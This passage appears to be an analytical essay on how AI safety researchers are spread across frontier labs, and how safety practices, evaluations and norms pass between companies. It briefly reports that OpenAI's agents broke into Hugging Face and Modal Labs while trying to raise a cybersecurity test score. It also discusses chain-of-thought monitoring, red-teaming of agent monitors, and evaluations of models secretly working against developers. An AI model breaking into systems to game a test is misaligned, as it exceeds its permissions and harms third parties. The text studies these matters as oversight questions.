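One critic replied that Shah relied too much on his experience of Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Shah accepted that this was possible, but he thought information flowed badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. He was willing to bet that most OpenAI and Anthropic employees with an opinion would agree. He also softened his original claim, saying the ten could probably check after the fact how the company had used its own models without disrupting much, especially if they combined this with analysis the company wanted anyway.

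So Shah and Shlegeris disagree less than it first seemed. Almost every safety measure has some downside, but sometimes it is small enough for colleagues to tolerate, and a team that has just done its colleagues a favour can probably ask for a bit more. One commenter suggested starting with safety measures that also improve the product, such as catching users' attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

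Shah's other objection was that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't achieve much, though he thought a well-chosen group might. A defender of the scenario accepted in reply that at least some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual, though not unknown, among safety researchers.

If one safety researcher in ten has these skills (an invented figure), a random group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one such person, but only a 26% chance of including two or more. Plans for dispersion that consider only the number of researchers overlook this problem, which choosing people deliberately would avoid. Brilliant researchers who dislike meetings could join a big team, while people who are good at winning over a sceptical manager could go to the careless labs.

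Even a well-chosen safety team could fail if the company wanted it to. According to one commenter, the company could keep its teams from seeing each other's work, or decide that people worried about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. It could also give its most important project to a tiny trusted group that uses AI to do most of the work. A ten-person safety team outside that group would then have little influence over the most dangerous system.

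### What share of staff changes a company's norms?

A more ambitious team might try to change what everyone at the company considers normal, so that a manager would be embarrassed to release a model without testing it properly. This might take a minimum share of the staff, much as a research group might need a minimum number of people.

The sociologist Damon Centola and three colleagues tested this idea in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, published in *Science* in 2018. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people up and showed both partners the same photograph of a face. Each partner suggested a name for the face, and the pair earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't.

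Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then had a minority always use the same alternative name, whatever their partners did. Most of the others kept the old name when this minority was less than about a quarter of the group, but most switched when it reached about a quarter. In one trial, a single person determined whether the minority succeeded.

A simplified version of the game helps explain why change can be sudden. In it, everyone outside the minority uses whichever name most of their last few partners used. If the minority is small, someone outside it occasionally meets several of its members in a row and switches to their name, but soon switches back. If the minority is larger, more people switch at once, so the others hear the new name more often and switch too. In a large group, the size of the minority needed to change the name depends on how many past partners people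 remember.

| Partners each person remembers | Committed share needed to change the name |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 17% |
| 11 | about 24% |
| 21 | about 30% |

The share of people needed to change a group's behavior is therefore not always a quarter. People with longer memories are harder to shift, and a company also has written procedures and senior staff with long-standing habits.

The experiment also differed from a frontier lab in ways that made change easier. Nobody cared which name won, whereas delaying a release costs a lab money and may send customers to a rival. The participants were equals, so nobody could overrule or fire the minority, as a chief executive could. The minority always used the same new name, but safety researchers disagree about which precautions are worthwhile, and a quarter of the staff might change nothing if they asked for five different things.

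Safety teams make up far less than a quarter of a lab's staff. If all 373 safety staff in Olson's count of four labs worked at one of them, they would be at least a quarter of its staff only if it had no more than about 1,500 employees. If changing a large lab's norms did require a quarter of its staff, neither concentrating safety researchers nor spreading them out would be likely to achieve it.

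But a small safety team may have potential allies elsewhere in the lab who share its concerns. In July 2026, more than 1,100 frontier lab employees signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). That is about three times as many as Olson counted in safety jobs. However, signing a statement takes much less commitment than arguing with your manager every week, and the signatories weren't necessarily spread evenly among the labs.

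The group making a decision may also be much smaller than the company. If 12 people decide whether to release a model, three of them make up a quarter of the group. A safety team of ten with a respected member in that group could have more influence than a team of fifty without one.

### Is Anthropic near a threshold and DeepMind out of reach?

Ray, the forum commenter who thought Anthropic might become the one good frontier lab, also thought a lab needed enough people who understood the danger. Replying to *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Ray argued that a company's decision-making is "fake" by default. Staff may hold meetings and write careful criteria, but the company ends up doing whatever its incentives favour. Ray thought Anthropic had a chance of fixing this because enough of its people, including some leaders, understood the danger. Ray considered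 DeepMind too large and complex, with too few people who understood. Ray added that equally pessimistic predictions about OpenAI had come true.

The two DeepMind recruiters who replied to Xu didn't really answer this. They may be right that DeepMind's safety teams are worth joining, even if nobody can change how the company makes its biggest decisions. Ray had said that only someone inside DeepMind who understood the problem and still thought it could be fixed would be convincing. But Ray expected confidentiality and office politics to keep Shah and Neel Nanda, another DeepMind safety researcher, from making such a case in public, so their silence is only weak evidence that Ray was right.

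Ray did say what would show that Anthropic had passed the threshold. The company would have to risk its reputation by explaining publicly why the danger is so hard to avoid, and have explicit plans to campaign, in at least some circumstances, for governments to shut down AI development worldwide for 20 years or more. Anthropic doesn't meet this very high standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks for laws to slow AI development but still considers stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

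Someone with a less demanding standard for safety culture could look at how labs have behaved when caution meant giving something up. The best-documented examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Ray's view of DeepMind remains largely untested.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the Superalignment team. The board controlled the company and had a legal duty to its mission rather than to investors. On paper, the four had more power over a frontier lab than almost anyone else worried about AI has had.

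Altman's removal lasted five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the firing. Altman came back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

The evidence is mixed on whether the crisis was a conflict between safety and profit, as it is often described. A law firm that later reviewed it for OpenAI concluded that the board had lost trust in Altman and hadn't acted out of concern for the safety of the company's products. Staff had other reasons to want Altman back, including a planned share sale that would have made many of them rich. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI's employees would have reacted to a well-explained decision to delay a dangerous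 model.

It is better evidence about power, because control of the board meant little once nearly everyone who could build the models was prepared to leave. A few safety researchers who win a formal veto could have as little power if their colleagues don't understand why they used it. For big decisions, this favours Ray's emphasis on culture over Shlegeris's quiet measures, though a smaller step such as running an extra test doesn't require the support of 700 colleagues.

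The balance of power between staff and managers may also be changing. OpenAI's staff could overrule the board because the company couldn't run without them. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, points out that its model Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks there. If AI systems do most of the research at a lab, managers will have less to fear from a walkout. Staff would then be less of a check on the chief executive, whichever side cared more about safety.

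### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, which should have put him in a good position to influence those launches. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that its culture was broken. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his complaint that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care.

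Robinson objects to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to be as careful as nuclear power stations have to be.

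This is one person's account, and OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. But Robinson had seen many launches and described himself as one of the company's longest-serving employees. A staff shortage doesn't obviously explain what he saw, because OpenAI had the most safety staff in Olson's count. The timing of the work may matter more. If managers have already promised a launch date, the person writing the safety report can describe a risk but may have no time to reduce it.

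OpenAI has sometimes slowed down. In 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and called it the first he had experienced "viscerally". Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI also delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Talk 1200's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

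An accident that frightens the chief executive may change a lab more in a week than a safety team can in a year. Managers then want to know what went wrong and what to do next, and they are likely to listen to someone who already has a workable plan. A team of ten with little everyday influence might do most of its good in the few weeks after an accident, if its members still work at the lab. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers shortly before Robinson left.

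Relying on accidents is risky because the first serious one might be too big to recover from. It also tends to produce temporary fixes. After Anthropic changed its pace of development earlier in the autumn, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the change was a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

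### Anthropic's training delay

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no accident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

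This is the best evidence for Ray's view of Anthropic. OpenAI paused training after a breach, whereas Anthropic says it acted before anything went wrong. Six weeks is also a lot to give up if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. That depends on the lab employing people who would notice and object, and safety-minded staff can be useful in this way even if they never win an argument. Their presence is less reassuring if the delay is genuine but barely slows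 the company.

The staff changes would be harder to fake. Anthropic had recently moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities research to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capabilities researchers. McAleese counted only 90 technical safety researchers at four labs combined. The comparison is loose, because many of the people who moved will work on security or preventing misuse, and they may need time to learn the work. Even so, one company's managers moved more people into safety-related work than an outside recruitment drive could realistically supply.

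A small team at a careless lab might therefore achieve more by convincing one senior manager than by doing all the safety work itself. If a team of ten persuaded the company to move 50 good engineers to safety, it would grow to six times its size. Shah's doubts about randomly chosen researchers apply here too, since persuading a senior manager takes unusual skill.

It is hard to tell from outside how much Anthropic's safety staff had to do with the delay. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and hardly needed a small safety team to explain them. But the company has said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing, so a delay was presumably easier to announce there than at a lab where most people would have resented it. Because leadership and staff culture at Anthropic both favor caution,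 their effects are almost impossible to separate. A safety team of the same size can't count on the same result at a lab with a hostile chief executive.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's strong safety culture didn't produce a convincing safety case. In August 2026, the company published a report on the risks from its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

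Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. A company with something to hide would probably have used that right, so the review is evidence of both a weakness in Anthropic's safety work and some willingness to hear about it.

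Other details suggest that plenty of work remains. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its own estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

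These findings complicate Shlegeris's exception for Anthropic. He assumed that the staff there would take the reasonable measures, leaving little for a newcomer to add. Yet a filter failed for eleven months without anyone noticing, and another careful person might have caught it. However, nobody at any lab may know how to rule out misalignment confidently. If so, Anthropic lacks a scientific discovery, and a recruit would help mainly by contributing to research that every lab needs.

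A company that publishes a 186-page report and lets outsiders criticise it will look worse than one that publishes three pages, so criticism of Anthropic's report doesn't show that its safety work is worse than its rivals'. A newcomer who wants to fill gaps will probably find more of them, and more basic ones, at a lab with two or three safety staff, but may also find that nobody there wants them filled.

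Anthropic has also dropped commitments in its frontier safety framework to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Calvin's list of complaints includes this decision. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility and responds with a list of choices that cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological misuse and support for a Californian safety law. Both lists are accurate but incomplete. A large safety staff evidently hasn't prevented Anthropic from giving itself more freedom, though it may have made the company more likely to use that freedom cautiously.

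Mowshowitz thinks people's opinion of Anthropic should depend on how difficult AI safety is. If good operations and real concern for safety are enough, Anthropic has faults it can fix. If the problem is much harder, the outlook is poor at every lab. How much the ten people at a careless company can achieve also depends on this difficulty. They can introduce ordinary precautions that a better company would already have, which might prevent many disasters if AI is fairly easy to control. But the ten people are very unlikely to solve a deep scientific problem alongside this work.

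### Do safety staff make a careless lab look respectable?

A safety team can help its employer in ways the team never intended. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell products to the public. A manager can also tell a safety researcher to do product work, and a researcher who refuses may lose their job.

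The essay's complaint that safety research helps to sell products also has some merit. Training models with human feedback, which alignment researchers helped to develop, made chatbots much more useful and much easier to sell. The suggestion that the ten should begin with measures that improve the product makes political sense inside a lab, but following it would make this problem worse.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, lists jobs at frontier labs and has received much of this criticism. One of its staff replied that working at a lab can be the best career step for some people, even in a job outside safety. Its advice also warns people to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm.

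Another commenter argued that if a safety-minded person turns down a job at a lab, someone less skilled and less worried will take it. The lab will look only slightly less respectable, and it will have one fewer employee who cares about the danger. The commenter added that beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, so a persuasive colleague who keeps warning that AI could kill everyone may shift what others think. The commenter even favoured taking jobs in capabilities research, because an engineer's warnings are harder to dismiss than a safety researcher's, which people can easily write off as part of the job.

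The critic replied that this treats the decision as an individual one, when a whole community could make it together. If respected organisations stopped recommending jobs at frontier labs, many people would notice that something was wrong. The critic would rather see less talented and less reputable people take those jobs.

The argument that someone else would take the job anyway is strongest at a lab like Anthropic, where plenty of good candidates want each position, so refusing an offer takes little respectability away from the company. At a careless lab with two or three safety staff, perhaps nobody comparable would take the job. One more person could therefore do a lot of good there, but she may also lend the company respectability it would otherwise lack. If people who favour dispersion count that good because she is hard to replace, they have to count the added respectability against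 it for the same reason.

A safety team at a careless lab could do harm if its existence reassured politicians so much that they dropped a testing law they were about to impose. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the lab has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a team of ten would cut that by a tenth, to 9%. Suppose also that the law would cut the risk to 7% without the team, or to 6.3% with it. The team then does more good than harm if the chance that it leads politicians to drop the law is below about 26%. If no law is coming anyway, the team can't do this harm, and its help is worth having.

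A chance of 26% seems far too high for ten people hardly any politician has heard of. It would be more plausible for a famous researcher whose arrival the company announces in a press release. The team might also make a law more likely by telling regulators if the company's precautions are poor, though their employer could make this difficult. A safety researcher would do well to find out what her contract would let her say about a careless lab before she joins it.

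## How do safety practices pass from one lab to another?

Where safety researchers worked would hardly matter if labs could adopt a safety practice just by reading about it. Anthropic, for example, could employ nearly every safety researcher, publish what they learned and let its rivals copy it. But if much of the knowledge stays in people's heads, a lab without its own experts will get little from even a very clear paper.

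Most safety practices combine written material with knowledge people pick up on the job. A paper on monitoring AI agents can include the code and the monitor's instructions, but it probably won't explain which alarms the team learned to ignore or how someone persuaded the product engineers to accept a delay.

### Why it takes expertise to use other people's research

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows. People who know a subject can more easily recognise that a new idea is valuable, understand it and apply it. This would help explain why firms that do their own research also make better use of research from elsewhere.

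A year earlier, the same two researchers had put the idea into an equation. In simplified form, a firm's useful knowledge, z, is:

z = M + γ(θS + T)

M is the firm's own research, S is its rivals' research, and θ is the share of that rival research that gets out. T is knowledge from universities, governments and other outsiders. γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, which runs from 0, if the firm can use nothing from outside, to 1, if it can use everything.

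Suppose a lab's rivals produce 80 units of safety research and publish half of it, and outsiders produce another 60, so 100 units are available to the lab. The lab has almost no safety staff. It produces 2 units itself and can use a tenth of what is available, so z, the total research it can draw on, is 12. It then hires five experts, who raise its own output to 7 units and its absorptive capacity from 0.1 to 0.6, and z rises to 67. Of the 55 extra units, 5 are the experts' own research and 50 come from research that was already freely available but that the lab couldn't use before.

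At a lab that could already use everything other labs publish, the same five people would add only their own 5 units. These numbers are invented, and the real difference could be much smaller, especially if managers won't let the newcomers apply what they know. But in this model, the more other labs publish, the more the first few experts at a neglected lab can add, because they have more published work to apply.

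Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that neglects a field early may never catch up, because it lacks the people who would notice it was falling behind. Similarly, a lab with no safety experts may sincerely believe it isn't missing anything.

AI agents could weaken this argument, since one person with good agents may now absorb as much as several people could before. But someone still has to decide whether a paper matters and whether its result holds for the lab's own models.

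Labs also influence how much of their safety work reaches others. A lab pays the whole cost of its research while rivals share the benefit, so it has reason to fund less research that other labs can use than would be best for everyone. It may also stop its staff from publishing. Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI, complained when he resigned in 2024 that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024).

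### What do new employees bring with them?

A lab can also acquire knowledge by hiring someone who has it. Economists often study this with patents, because a patent lists the earlier patents it builds on. If a firm starts citing a recruit's old patents after she arrives, she has probably brought some knowledge with her.

In a 2011 study, Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal compared the patents of inventors who changed firms with similar patents whose inventors hadn't moved. Hiring an inventor raised the new firm's use of her earlier inventions by about 219%, so a firm that would otherwise have cited them 10 times cited them about 32 times. Her colleagues learned some of what she knew, but almost half of the increase came from the recruit building on her own ideas, and her share shrank surprisingly little over the years.

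In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. They found that the new employer learned more if it was less attached to its established lines of research, if the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and if the engineer worked outside its main area of technology.

A safety researcher who joins a lab with hardly any safety staff usually meets the last two conditions. The lab may not meet the first, since a company racing to train larger models has strong habits. The lab's size may matter too. Palomeras and Melero (2010), in *Markets for Inventors*, cite earlier research in which hiring transferred knowledge less effectively to larger start-ups than to smaller ones.

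Knowledge also flows back to the employer that loses someone. *Learning from Those Who Left* (2013) found that firms became more likely to cite the company a former employee had joined, particularly if it was far away. People presumably keep in touch with their old colleagues. If so, a researcher who leaves Anthropic for Meta may help the two labs learn from each other, provided the labs let their researchers talk.

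Patents are a rough guide to safety work because nobody patents habits such as asking awkward questions before a release. A patent citation also doesn't prove that a firm did anything useful with the idea. Following a few safety practices from lab to lab makes it easier to see how they spread.

### Training from human feedback

In 2017, six researchers, most of them at OpenAI or DeepMind, published a way to train an AI system on human preferences. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score, r, that would predict these choices:

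P(A preferred to B) = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾)

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the model predicts a person will choose A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

For the next five years, the method moved largely with the people who knew it. One of the 2017 authors went from DeepMind to OpenAI and helped apply the method to language models there. Two others helped found Anthropic, which published its own version in 2022. A researcher who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI later helped build Sparrow, a chatbot trained in a similar way, at DeepMind.

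The method then spread to companies that had employed none of these people. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it described its own version in detail. Its researchers had collected more than a million comparisons and also used some that Anthropic and OpenAI had made public. By then a good engineering team could learn the method from papers, data and free software.

Profit sped up the spread of training on human feedback. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size, so any company that wanted to sell a chatbot had a reason to learn the method. A monitor that makes AI agents slower and more expensive has no such advantage. Other safety methods will therefore probably spread less easily than human feedback did.

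### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

The three policies were clearly the same kind of document. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that biology laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI rated risks from low to critical, and Google DeepMind listed Critical Capability Levels. Under each policy, the lab tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger precautions if the model passes a threshold.

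The practice of publishing safety frameworks could spread without people changing jobs. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been promoting the idea to several companies, and Anthropic thanked it for its help. Governments added pressure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published one that month, and xAI published a draft.

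Legal deadlines have since had a similar effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

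The spread of frameworks is therefore weak evidence that safety practices have spread too, since a policy writer can read a rival's framework in an afternoon and produce something similar in a month. Running the tests takes people who can get a model to show its full abilities and can recognize when a reassuring result comes from a bad test. With only two or three safety staff, xAI can publish a framework as long as Anthropic's without being able to carry it out.

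Weak safety practices can also spread between labs. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under such a clause, a careless lab could weaken precautions at a lab with a much larger safety team. Someone who persuaded the careless lab to keep its safeguards would help protect those at both labs.

### Written descriptions of a model's character

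Several labs now write down how they want a model to behave and use the text in training. DeepMind's Sparrow had 23 rules in 2022, such as not pretending to be human. That December, Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI. A model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the lab trains the model on the rewritten answers. The model also compares pairs of answers against the principles, which replaces some of the human feedback.

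When Anthropic published the principles for its model Claude in May 2023, it said it had based some of them on DeepMind's rules for Sparrow. This is a clear case of one lab copying another's published work without anyone having to change jobs, and DeepMind probably lost nothing by it.

OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024 and later gave up the copyright so that anyone could reuse it. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in 2026 and gave up the copyright too. The idea of writing such a document and letting the public read it spread between the labs, but the texts differ. OpenAI's sets out whose instructions take priority, while Anthropic's puts more emphasis on explaining why Claude should behave in a certain way. The Future of Life Institute still considers Anthropic the industry leader in this kind of openness.

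A rival lab could easily copy either document, but it would find it harder to tell whether its model actually follows the document or has only learned to sound as if it does. Labs have published some of their methods for checking this, but those methods are still being developed, and interpreting the results takes experts that a small lab lacks.

### When labs test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's released models. Both companies switched off some of their usual safeguards for the tests and published the results that August.

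Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but made more things up.

An exercise like this transfers more than a paper does. Each team sees what the other thought worth testing, and runs its own tests on a model that nobody on the team helped to train. But the labs didn't exchange unreleased models or training details. Both also needed enough staff to design tests, run them and argue about the results, which a lab with two or three safety researchers could hardly manage.

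Cooperation was fragile even then. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking Claude's terms of use and cut off the company's ordinary access. Anthropic said that access for safety testing would continue.

Researchers from rival labs also write papers together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had 41 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The paper argued that reading this reasoning is one of the few ways to catch a model planning something harmful, and recommended that developers avoid training methods that would make it unreadable.

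Three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had started the project while working outside the labs. They later joined OpenAI, where Balesni worked to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

No lab can keep AI reasoning readable across the industry alone, because if one company gains an advantage from a model that reasons in a form people can't read, the others will be tempted to follow. An agreement between labs needs someone inside each company who understands the problem and has the trust of senior managers. This is a stronger reason for spreading researchers across labs than the need to copy techniques, because researchers at Anthropic can't commit Meta to an agreement, however many of them there are.

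### What outside evaluators can carry between labs

METR and the UK AI Security Institute are well placed to spread safety practices because they work with several labs at once. In 2024, for example, the institute tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, so labs that install it benefit from years of other people's work.

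An outside organization can pass a safety practice from one lab to another without anyone changing employer. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR later did similar work at OpenAI, and the two have provisionally agreed to repeat it.

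METR can't freely tell one lab what it saw at another. As it explains in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased models, and they use codenames when discussing them. Labs wouldn't let METR in without such rules, but the rules mean that another METR researcher working with a second lab may not know what the first lab got wrong. METR can pass on general lessons, such as a better way to test a monitor, but often not the details that would make a warning convincing.

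Sometimes a lab withholds evidence because its rivals might learn from it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the information could speed up other developers. This worry is reasonable and applies to a lot of safety research, because the facts that show how dangerous a model might become can also show how to build it.

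Evaluators also depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. For the report on early 2026, METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, and none had the right to approve the final report. But any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important enough, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't use the report to tell which lab most needs help.

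xAI took no part in that exercise and isn't among the five companies METR names as past partners. Voluntary evaluation will tend to reach the labs that are willing to be examined, and those are probably not the ones with the fewest experts.

### Can evaluators work like employees?

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in arose too early in development for a test just before release to catch it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures and habits, which an outsider can't see by questioning a model.

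In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. OpenAI adopted the idea within days, when Sam Altman made the same promise. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, but their terms were much narrower than Altman's promise.

| Group | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
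| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase concentrates on that one run |
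| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks, and the organization writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and can give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

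Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but thought it clearly fell short of what Altman had promised.

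These visiting groups will still see far more than an outsider usually does. If they later work at other labs, they will bring experience that no paper contains, even if they can't share the details. But they can't replace resident experts, because they won't be there if an engineer switches off a monitor after their visit ends.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A lot of knowledge passes between labs through ordinary conversation, as when a researcher describes a puzzling result and a friend at another organisation recognises it. In October 2026, it became much less clear how far such conversations could safely go.

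On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (as cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

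OpenAI later cited a pattern of misconduct for firing the three safety researchers but didn't disclose specific reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also didn't link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation, on which two of the three had worked. OpenAI insists that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

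The researchers replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outsiders more than their jobs required. They also deny leaking a story to The Information about a new kind of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They point out that the leak had damaged their own efforts to agree with other companies on limits for such models.

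Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them with other companies, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.

Wang's case had little to do with outside groups. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

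OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right, and both sides could be partly right. Korbak and colleagues say the company was still working out its policies for the investigation while it was under way, so a researcher could have acted in good faith and still done something that a manager thought was obviously off limits. OpenAI also has good reasons to guard its secrets, since a careless message could help a rival or a hacker.

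The effect on other employees depends more on what those employees believe than on who was right. The three dismissed employees warn that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, because conduct that seemed normal one month could get them fired the next. The three have an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect. But three sudden dismissals without a public explanation are unlikely to have made anyone more willing to talk.

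They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI invited in METR and three other groups a few weeks later. But the new arrangements leave less room for informal talk. NPR reported that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would probably make employees hesitate to raise worries about their own managers.

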